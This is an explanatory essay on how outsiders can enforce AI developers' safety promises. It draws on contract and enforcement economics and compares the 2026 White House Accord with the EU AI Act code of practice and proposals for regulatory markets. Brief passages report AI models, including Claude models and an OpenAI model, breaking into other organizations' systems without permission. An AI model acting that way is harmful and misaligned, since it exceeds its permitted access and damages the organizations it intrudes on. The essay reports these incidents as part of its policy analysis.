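# Third-party enforcement of agreements governing AI developers

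## What it takes for an outsider to enforce an agreement

In third-party enforcement, someone who is not a party to an agreement finds breaches of it and imposes consequences for them. A civil court does this when it awards damages for a broken contract, and arbitrators, auditors, licensing bodies and insurers can each do part of the job. The subject has come up in AI policy because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many promises about safety in voluntary pledges, company charters, published safety policies and deals with governments. Inside a company, the people responsible for holding it to such promises are often subject to the same commercial goals as the people they watch. Whether an outsider can do better depends on problems that economists and lawyers have long studied, mostly in the context of merchants, coal mines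 and prisons.

### Enforcement with and without an outsider

*Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, by the economic historian Douglass North, lists the sources of enforcement: retaliation by the other side, codes of conduct that people impose on themselves, social sanctions, and a coercive third party, meaning the state. Retaliation is second-party enforcement, as when a buyer who receives rotten goods withholds payment. An agreement is self-enforcing when each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it, usually because a cheat would lose future business or a reputation worth more than the gain from cheating once.

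Both arrangements suit trade better than AI safety. A cheated trader knows about the loss and can stop dealing with the cheat. If a developer skips a safety test it promised to run, the people at risk are mostly members of the public. They did not sign the agreement, will probably never hear about the skipped test, and have no payment to withhold.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models when reputation alone can keep traders honest, and what an outsider adds when it can't. The traders face a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, both earn nothing. In a single deal, a trader always does better by cheating. Over many deals, honesty can last even among people who rarely meet the same partner, so long as everyone knows who cheated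 last time and punishes the cheat. For example, if a cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1, honesty holds when traders value the next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. But if traders know only their own past dealings and never meet the same partner twice, the only stable outcome is that everyone cheats every time.

The remedy in the model is a private judge, the "law merchant", named after the commercial law of medieval Europe. The judge has no police. Each deal goes like this:

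1. Before dealing, a trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A cheated trader can complain, at a further cost, but only after having paid for the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and later partners who ask will hear of it and refuse honest trade.

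Write Q for the query fee, C for the cost of complaining, α for what cheating pays, δ for the weight a trader puts on the next round relative to this one, and f(J) for what it costs a cheat to pay a judgment J. The system holds together when

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The right-hand side is the minimum judgment, which must cost the cheat at least the extra profit from cheating and be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim. The left-hand side is the maximum, the value of all the honest trade still to come, because a cheat facing a larger judgment would leave instead of paying. In the harshest example that Milgrom and colleagues give, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in transfer. The minimum is then 6 times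 the honest profit. With δ at 0.9, the maximum is two-thirds times 9, which is also 6, so the system just holds.

An enforcer that cannot use force can therefore work, but the most it can take from a cheat is the value of continued membership. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a frontier developer. A trader in the model shuns a known cheat because the cheat would rob him next. A company that buys access to an AI model loses little when the developer skips a test of, say, whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and it would give up a useful product by joining a boycott.

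The model's historical basis is also shaky. It drew on the Champagne fairs, a cycle of trade fairs that dominated European commerce for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza until the victims got compensation, which was a boycott backed by a ruler. The model's logic still holds, but the mechanism it describes probably never ran a continent's trade on its own. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions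 the historical doubt and still sees a use for the idea wherever law exists but costs too much to invoke.

### The overseer on the payroll

Most companies appoint an internal judge, such as a safety team, a compliance officer or a board committee, before looking outside. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf. The agent has other interests and knows things the principal does not, either because the agent had private information from the start or because the agent takes actions the principal never sees. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the ideal solution as a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but real people cannot write such a contract.

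An internal overseer formally acts for the public or for the company's founding mission, but is also management's agent, because management sets the overseer's pay, controls what the overseer sees and can end the appointment. For example, a safety lead who must decide whether to delay a launch may be paid partly in company stock, which would rise if the launch went well. She may also get most of her information about the model from the team that wants to launch it. If she blocks too many releases, she can expect a smaller budget or a new boss. Even if she is entirely honest, she may pass models that an outsider would have stopped, because in every doubtful case she is under pressure to approve.

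An outsider with a veto may still be unable to enforce it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the capacity to make it stick. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but it lacked the real authority to keep him out and took him back within days.

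An outsider escapes all this only if its money, information and appointment come from somewhere else. An auditor whom the audited company picks and pays has much the same problem as the safety lead. A developer that expects an outsider to read every test result could also respond by running fewer tests, a drawback that advocates of outside scrutiny may overlook. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent has less reason to gather information when the principal has both the right to intervene and the knowledge to use it. Compulsory tests would partly solve this problem, but only for dangers that someone has already thought to test for.

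### Terms that a stranger can check

Even an independent outsider needs something definite to enforce, and agreements often don't provide it. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't settle what each party must do in every situation. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many possible impurities to list in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but costs more to burn, and the contract has no term about ash, so the mine can charge the plant a great deal to switch to low-ash coal.

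Hart asks who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out. He calls this the residual control right, and it normally belongs to the owner. If a contract with a mine doesn't mention ash, for example, the mine's owner decides about it. By the same reasoning, a developer that owns its models decides everything its safety promises leave out, unless the agreement gives that decision to someone else.

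Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, sorts the usual explanations for gaps in agreements into three: the parties cannot foresee everything, writing it all down would cost too much, and courts can enforce a term only if they understand it and can verify the facts it depends on. The need for proof limits third-party enforcement the most. It rests on the distinction between observable facts, which the parties can see, and verifiable facts, which someone can also prove to an outside judge.

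A court can check a developer's promise that "we ran the test before release" using a dated log, a copy of the results and the release date, and the judge need know nothing about machine learning. The promise that "the model is safe enough to release" is harder to check because it doesn't specify for whom the model must be safe, against which misuse, with which safeguards switched on, or for how long after release. Engineers at the company might observe from the results that the model is not ready, and all agree, but this would still be hard to prove to a court because the company can find experts who draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. Often even the developer does not know whether the model is safe enough, which makes the promise harder still to enforce.

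In theory, a carefully drafted contract can depend on a fact that both sides can see but no court can verify. Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which that fact is the mine's cost. The mine's manager announces the cost. The power plant may challenge the figure, and if it does, the manager pays a large fine to a third party. The manager then gets an offer to supply coal at a price halfway between the two sides' figures. Accepting would lose money if the announced cost were true, so a manager who accepts has exposed the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If the manager declines, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. Under the model's assumptions, everyone tells the truth from the start. Eighteen years after the scheme was published, Hart knew of no one who had used one like it, and he concluded that real parties are not as rational as it requires. Even with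 rational parties, it would do little for a fact that neither side can see.

So drafters choose terms that are easy to measure, but this can distort behaviour. When only some parts of a job are measurable, strong rewards for those parts pull effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the standard examples: teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test, and mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs look for extra repairs to make. Economists sometimes advise weakening the incentive on the measurable task, even where a strong one is feasible. Hart's example of private prisons is closer to a regulated company's situation. Government contracts with these prisons cover food, hygiene, health care and much else in detail, but are much weaker on the use of force and the quality of guards, and a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. A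 developer could likewise run every listed test on the listed date but spend less on the people who work out what the results mean.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had a different agent in mind, the AI system itself. They argue that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior during training, resembles an incomplete contract. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so they should expect some mismatch between the formula and what people want, and plan for it. The part of their argument that applies best to companies is about how gaps in a contract get filled. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, employers and ordinary manners all discourage breaking it. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes goes straight into the vase.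 On this account, human contracts work because outside institutions supply the missing terms as well as punish breaches of the written ones.

This suggests a way to handle "safe enough". The parties can leave the term vague and name an outsider to decide what it requires when the time comes and more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the deliberate reasons for leaving a contract incomplete. The enforcer then has to determine only whether the named assessor approved the release, which can be answered, and not whether the release was in fact safe enough, which can't. The agreement now depends on the assessor's judgment and on how the assessor was chosen.

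### How large a penalty has to be

Even a provable breach will happen if it pays. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the basic rule for someone who weighs risks at their average value: the person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, put it at the center of modern economic work on law enforcement. For agreements it helps to split the probability in two, since an enforcer can discover a breach and then do nothing about it. A penalty deters a breach when

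chance of detection × chance that a penalty follows × penalty ≥ gain from the breach.

The following numbers are invented. A developer stands to gain $200 million by releasing a model early, without a test that it promised to run. The chance that an outsider finds out is 0.3, and the chance that a penalty then follows is 0.5, so the overall chance of a penalty is 0.15. To deter the breach, the penalty has to be at least $200 million divided by 0.15, or about $1.33 billion. A fine equal to the gain would cost the developer $30 million on average and leave it $170 million ahead. If inspectors had good access and the rules were clear, so that the two chances rose to 0.8 and 0.9, the penalty needed would fall by over $1 billion, to about $278 million.

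That matters because offenders cannot pay more than they have. An offender who cannot pay for the full harm, whom lawyers call judgment-proof, has less to fear than the formula requires. A start-up worth $500 million cannot pay $1.33 billion, so the combined chance would have to reach 0.4 to deter it with a fine alone. Polinsky and Shavell advise raising the fine to the limit of the offender's wealth before considering prison, which costs society more to impose.

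The formula above compares the expected fine with the gain from a breach, which suits a promise that everyone wants kept whatever the benefits of breaking it. Polinsky and Shavell would instead match the expected fine to the harm, so that people go ahead with acts whose benefits exceed the damage. The formula also treats a company as one person, but an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, and who will have left by the time the fine arrives, makes a different calculation.

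The chance of detection depends a good deal on who is looking. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when victims know who injured them, private lawsuits make use of that knowledge, which may be why contract law relies mostly on such suits. When victims cannot identify the culprits, the case for public investigators is stronger, because finding them takes effort and sometimes force. Public investigators seem better suited to detecting a skipped safety test, because it may harm no one for months and then injure many people who cannot trace the harm to its source.

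### Five questions, and the enforcer's own enforcer

Any scheme for outside enforcement, whether its enforcer is a court or an insurance company, has to answer five questions:

1. **Who writes the terms?** A developer that drafts its own promises can pick easy ones, or keep the vague ones for itself to interpret.
2. **Who sees the evidence?** This largely fixes the chance of detection.
3. **Who decides that there was a breach?** Whoever does also decides, in practice, what the vague terms mean.
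4. **What follows from a breach?** The answer might be a fine, a lost license, a lawsuit or just bad publicity, and it has to outweigh the gain after discounting for the chance of escape.
5. **Who pays the enforcer?** The safety lead's troubles began with her pay, and an outsider's can too.

Even if all five questions have good answers, the enforcer may still fail, because it is an agent like any other. Tirole, discussing why governments grant patents instead of asking a judge to price each invention, lists the reasons people might distrust such a judge: the judge might be incompetent, have too little incentive to become informed, or collude with one of the parties. A second enforcer could watch the first for these failings, but it would need watching too.

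Milgrom and colleagues offer a partial way out of the regress. In their model, the judge earns a fee on every deal and so loses income when traders stay away. If the judge threatens to blacken an honest trader's record unless the trader pays a bribe, a trader who expects one payment to bring endless further demands will refuse and take no more part in that round. The judge then loses the fee, so under the right conditions extortion is unprofitable. They found bribery much harder to deter when a trader really does have an unpaid judgment and wants it hidden, because both sides gain from the bargain and the people it harms have no part in it. An assessor who depends on developers' fees faces the same temptation when a client would prefer to see a finding left out.

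Competition among enforcers is sometimes proposed as a way to keep them impartial, but it favors lenient assessors when AI developers choose their own. At the Champagne fairs, foreign merchants could often choose between the count's courts and a town's, and church courts were also open for part of the year. Edwards and Ogilvie think this rivalry gave each court a reason to judge impartially. Merchants had some reason to want a fair court because they might be creditors at one fair and debtors at the next. A developer has less reason to want a fair assessor because it is always the party being assessed.

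## Two signed texts: the White House Accord and the EU code of practice

The largest AI developers have signed two very different safety documents. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promised to hire outside assessors, but no one is responsible for penalizing a company that doesn't. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025, and the regulator that oversees it can order a model off the market. Some companies signed both documents and some signed only one, so comparing them gives a rough test of what an enforcer adds.

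### One page of terms

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here means AI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term.

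Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they turn up.
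3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the hacking clause. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

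The layers resemble those in financial reporting, where companies have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. In the United States, those layers rest on a statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A listed company's audit committee must hire the outside auditor itself, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit, and a separate public body inspects the auditors. The Accord has similar layers but none of these safeguards. It has no test of who counts as independent, no standard for the auditor to apply and no penalty. It also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing.

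The White House Accord at first had no deadlines. In December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

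The dates make some of the terms checkable, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by hiring a small consultancy for a week, just as it can by giving a team of experts full access to its servers, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board committee is almost impossible to break, because a company that holds no meeting can still say that it aimed to hold one.

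### The case for self-policing

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports his reasons for going no further. He said that developers already did "tremendous self-policing" and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. The vice president also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

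The objection about complexity has some merit, because the people who best understand a new model mostly work for the company that made it, and an outside inspector who understands it badly may approve a dangerous release or block a harmless one. But the same objection applies to the Accord's third layer, which requires an outsider to get into the models and judge the controls. If an auditor hired by the company can do this, it is hard to see why one hired by the government could not. The police agencies on Trump's list can pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but a developer that skips an audit it promised has probably committed no crime.

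The evidence on self-policing is mixed. Three of the signatories had disclosed embarrassing incidents, which suggests that some self-policing is real. But Duball cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of its models breached the AI company Hugging Face. If the report is right, employees saw the problem but lacked the authority to act on it. Outside oversight is supposed to correct this weakness of internal oversight.

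Supporters and critics disagree mostly about what should come next. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions of AI governance open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

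The signatories have one reason to comply besides conscience. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so a company that ignores them may help bring about a statute it would like less. This is a form of second-party enforcement, with the government in the role of the cheated trader. It is weak while the president opposes new legislation and Congress is deadlocked, as Duball describes.

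### What happened to the 2023 promises

The White House had tried this before, on July 21, 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that included Nvidia, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was assigned to check compliance in the meantime.

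Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani later did so on their own initiative. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

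The researchers could grade only what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, so a zero here doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The scores measure how far an outsider can confirm that companies kept their word, not how far they kept it, though the first matters more to an enforcer. Two years after the promise, the public could confirm almost nothing about weight security.

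In March 2025, for example, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published no safety report on it for several weeks, explaining that the release was "experimental". The 2023 commitment covered significant public releases, but nobody outside Google had the authority to decide whether an experimental release open to the public counted as one, so Google's interpretation stood. Critics complained, Google published the report in April, and no further action followed.

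### Could deception law do the enforcing?

An existing regulator might enforce a pledge that has no enforcer of its own. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has used it against broken public promises since the late 1990s. This use is best known from privacy cases. No general federal law required websites to publish a privacy policy, but most did, and when a company broke its own policy, the FTC sued for deception. This made voluntary statements binding, at least on companies the FTC had time to pursue.

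Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a deception case requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. If a developer states on its website that an independent auditor has tested its controls, and no auditor has, that is an ordinary false claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. "We will work toward robust controls" is much safer for the company, because no particular fact would make it false.

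It is less clear whether a text signed at the White House counts as commerce. California's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had issued press releases and written to newspapers and university officials to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held, four to three, that these statements could be commercial speech, and so open to a false advertising suit, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to likely buyers. By the same reasoning, a developer that cites the Accord to reassure customers could face such a suit in California even if the signing ceremony was political.

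Weak penalties are a bigger obstacle. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court also ended the agency's long-standing practice of going straight to court to recover consumers' money. Cases usually end in a settlement with an order to stop, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer's expected fine for a first breach of a safety pledge is therefore close to zero.

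The FTC is also unlikely to look for cases at the moment. In December 2025 it cited the administration's AI policy when it withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC off the list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the Accord's deadlines, so he helped draw up promises that the FTC would be responsible for enforcing. State attorneys general have similar laws and may be more willing to use them. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the FTC Act. In California, since a 2004 ballot measure, they must have lost money or property through the deception, and few people could show that a missing audit caused them such a loss.

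European law addresses the question more directly. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it can be misleading for a trader to break a code of conduct it has publicly claimed to follow. The commitment must be verifiable and firm rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to change a consumer's decision. On that test, "hire an external auditor by December 31" would probably qualify, but "aim to hold a meeting" would not. This gives companies a reason to write aspirational commitments instead of firm ones.

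### How the EU code came about

Unlike the Accord, the EU's code of practice builds on an existing law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the European market. It places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act makes these duties compulsory but does not detail how to meet them, so the code provides the details.

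The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, ran the drafting. It appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs. About a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups took part. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on July 10, 2025, two months late. Developers did not write the text, but they were involved in the process. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big model providers had privileged access through separate workshops.

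The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

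A provider that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Providers that follow the code can rely on it to show compliance, while others must show it in some other way that the Commission finds adequate. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, because it will know less about what they do. Signing therefore gives a provider more predictability, but also commits it to specific promises that a regulator can cite.

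The safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework for managing severe risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might contain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, with sections on evaluation standards, who inside the company is responsible for which risks, and independent external assessors.

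The code is more exact than the Accord about outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is if the company searched early and openly for evaluators and found nobody suitable, though it must then account for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment. Signatories must also give outside researchers some free access to the model after release, and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The developer still chooses and pays the evaluators who test before release.

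### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only a year later, on August 2, 2026. (Models already on the market before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply.) The Commission acts through the AI Office, which can proceed in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider, and fine a provider that gives false answers.
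2. If the answers are insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, up to and including source code.
3. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
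4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This reasoned warning entitles the Office to investigate but doesn't require it to act. The panel still partly answers the worry that a regulator might be too timid or too ill-informed to investigate.

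A provider can be fined for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code as such. The code is evidence of what the Act requires, and the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

| | White House Accord | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | The White House and the companies | Lawmakers write the duties; appointed experts wrote the details |
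| Who sees the evidence? | The company's auditor and board committee | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators |
| Who decides that there was a breach? | Nobody | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| What follows from a breach? | Bad publicity, perhaps legislation | Orders, fines, removal from the market |
| Who pays the enforcer? | The company pays its auditor | The public pays the AI Office; the company pays its evaluators |

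Whether the fine is large enough to deter a company depends on its turnover. In the invented example of a developer that gains $200 million by skipping a promised test, the fine had to be about $1.33 billion when the overall chance of punishment was 0.15. A cap of 3% allows a fine that large only if annual turnover exceeds about $44 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had turnover of about $350 billion in 2024, so its cap would be above $10 billion. A developer with $10 billion in sales could be fined at most $300 million, and would be deterred only if the chance of punishment rose to about two-thirds. The power to demand documents and test the model can raise that chance. But the prospect of losing the European market would probably deter a smaller developer more than the fine.

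### Does a named enforcer change conduct?

The fining power is too new to have much of a record. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. It has not been quick under similar laws. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, and imposed its first fine two years later. On that timetable, a first AI Act fine might come in 2028. By then, a developer that releases a new model every few months could have released several more.

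A faster regulator has already changed a developer's behavior. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Service resumed four weeks later, after the company published clearer information about how it used personal data, gave people a way to object to its use for training, and added an age check. OpenAI met these specific demands because it wanted to return to the Italian market. Checking for an age gate is much easier than checking whether a company has properly assessed a biological risk, so this success may not carry over to risk assessments.

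xAI offers a weaker hint. In February 2025 it published a draft of its safety framework and promised a final version within three months, then missed the deadline without any penalty. The final version appeared in August, less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties took effect. The coincidence of dates proves little, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But it is what one would expect if a company takes a legal date more seriously than one it has set for itself.

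However, the leading developers had adopted many of the code's measures before anyone could compel them to. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. If the code mostly matches what careful companies already did, their compliance with it shows little about enforcement. The code should have the most effect on less careful companies, and on careful ones when money is short.

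The standard objection is that an enforcer deters companies from signing. Meta, for example, signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Accord in 2026, neither of which had an enforcer, but refused to sign the EU code, which did. xAI signed all of the Accord but only a third of the code. An agreement that binds only its signatories can lose the riskiest companies this way, and its enforcer may end up policing the companies that least need it.

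The pattern isn't perfect, since Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the Accord. More importantly, Meta's refusal to sign the code hurt the EU less than it might seem, because the AI Act covers Meta regardless. Meta gave up the easier way of showing that it complies. The reply is therefore strongest against voluntary agreements that add an enforcer but have no law behind them, and weaker against codes that spell out a law's requirements.

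A company can still avoid the law by staying out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Few developers would give up Europe entirely, but threatening to do so gives them some leverage in negotiations, as does threatening not to sign the code. The code's drafters wanted major developers to sign, which may help explain why a company can skip outside evaluation of a new model by arguing that it is about as safe as an old one. The company makes that judgment first, and the AI Office can only review it afterwards.

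## Regulatory markets: private regulators licensed by government

In a regulatory market, government would decide what results it wanted and license several competing private organizations to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one. These organizations would write detailed rules and punish companies that broke them, whereas the outside evaluators that developers hire under the EU code can only test and report. Clark and Hadfield (2020) set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, after first circulating it in December 2019.

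Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, also co-wrote the 2018 paper on incomplete contracts and AI alignment. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023), a revised version, disclosed that Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. Both authors therefore had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate, although it would bind those companies much more tightly than their signed pledges do.

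### Two gaps in ordinary regulation

In *Regulatory Markets*, the current version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that AI regulation has two deficits. The technical deficit is a shortage of rules precise enough for an engineer to follow. Canada's toy regulations contain rules of this kind. A doll fails if a sample of its fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within a second and the flame travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. Western governments have written nothing so exact about what makes an AI system "fair" or "robust", and most hope that industry standards bodies will supply the detail. But ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to set its own objectives, assess the effects of its systems and keep records, and still leaves the company to decide what is safe enough.

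Private regulation has a democratic deficit when private bodies make political choices without answering to voters. Most of the experts who draft international standards work for the companies that will adopt them. The public has to buy copies of the standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen on AI. Few people objected when engineers standardized screw threads, or even steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions. People disagree a great deal about how much bias to accept in a hiring system, and they can vote out a legislator who makes that choice badly but not a private standards body.

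Developers have the expertise to fix the first deficit, but their managers choose the goals. Governments can legitimately choose the goals but lack the expertise, so the proposal separates choosing the goals from the technical work of meeting them.

China's experience suggests, however, that the technical deficit isn't inevitable. Within about a year of a 2023 regulation on generative AI, a Chinese standards body turned it into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how this approach affects the quality and cost of the systems. But it shows that a government can quickly produce exact rules for AI if it accepts rules limited to what a set of test questions can measure.

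### How the market would work

The scheme has five steps:

1. Government sets the outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licenses as private regulators, and must show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must sign a contract with a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and switch later.
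4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and monitors its clients. It can fine them, order audits or take away their permission to operate.
5. Government audits the private regulators, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the license of any that fails.

Regulators would compete on method and price but, at least in theory, not on strictness, because government sets the result that all of them must reach. Clark and Hadfield expect the prospect of profit to draw engineers from AI companies to start-ups that build better oversight tools. Governments are unlikely to fund such tools on the necessary scale. In 2017, Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total.

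Their worked example concerns commercial drones. A drone uses an AI model to recognize what its camera sees, and an attacker can fool such a model by changing an image very slightly. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and an image-recognition model labeled it a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can do this without access to the model's inner workings, and sometimes by altering physical objects instead of digital images.

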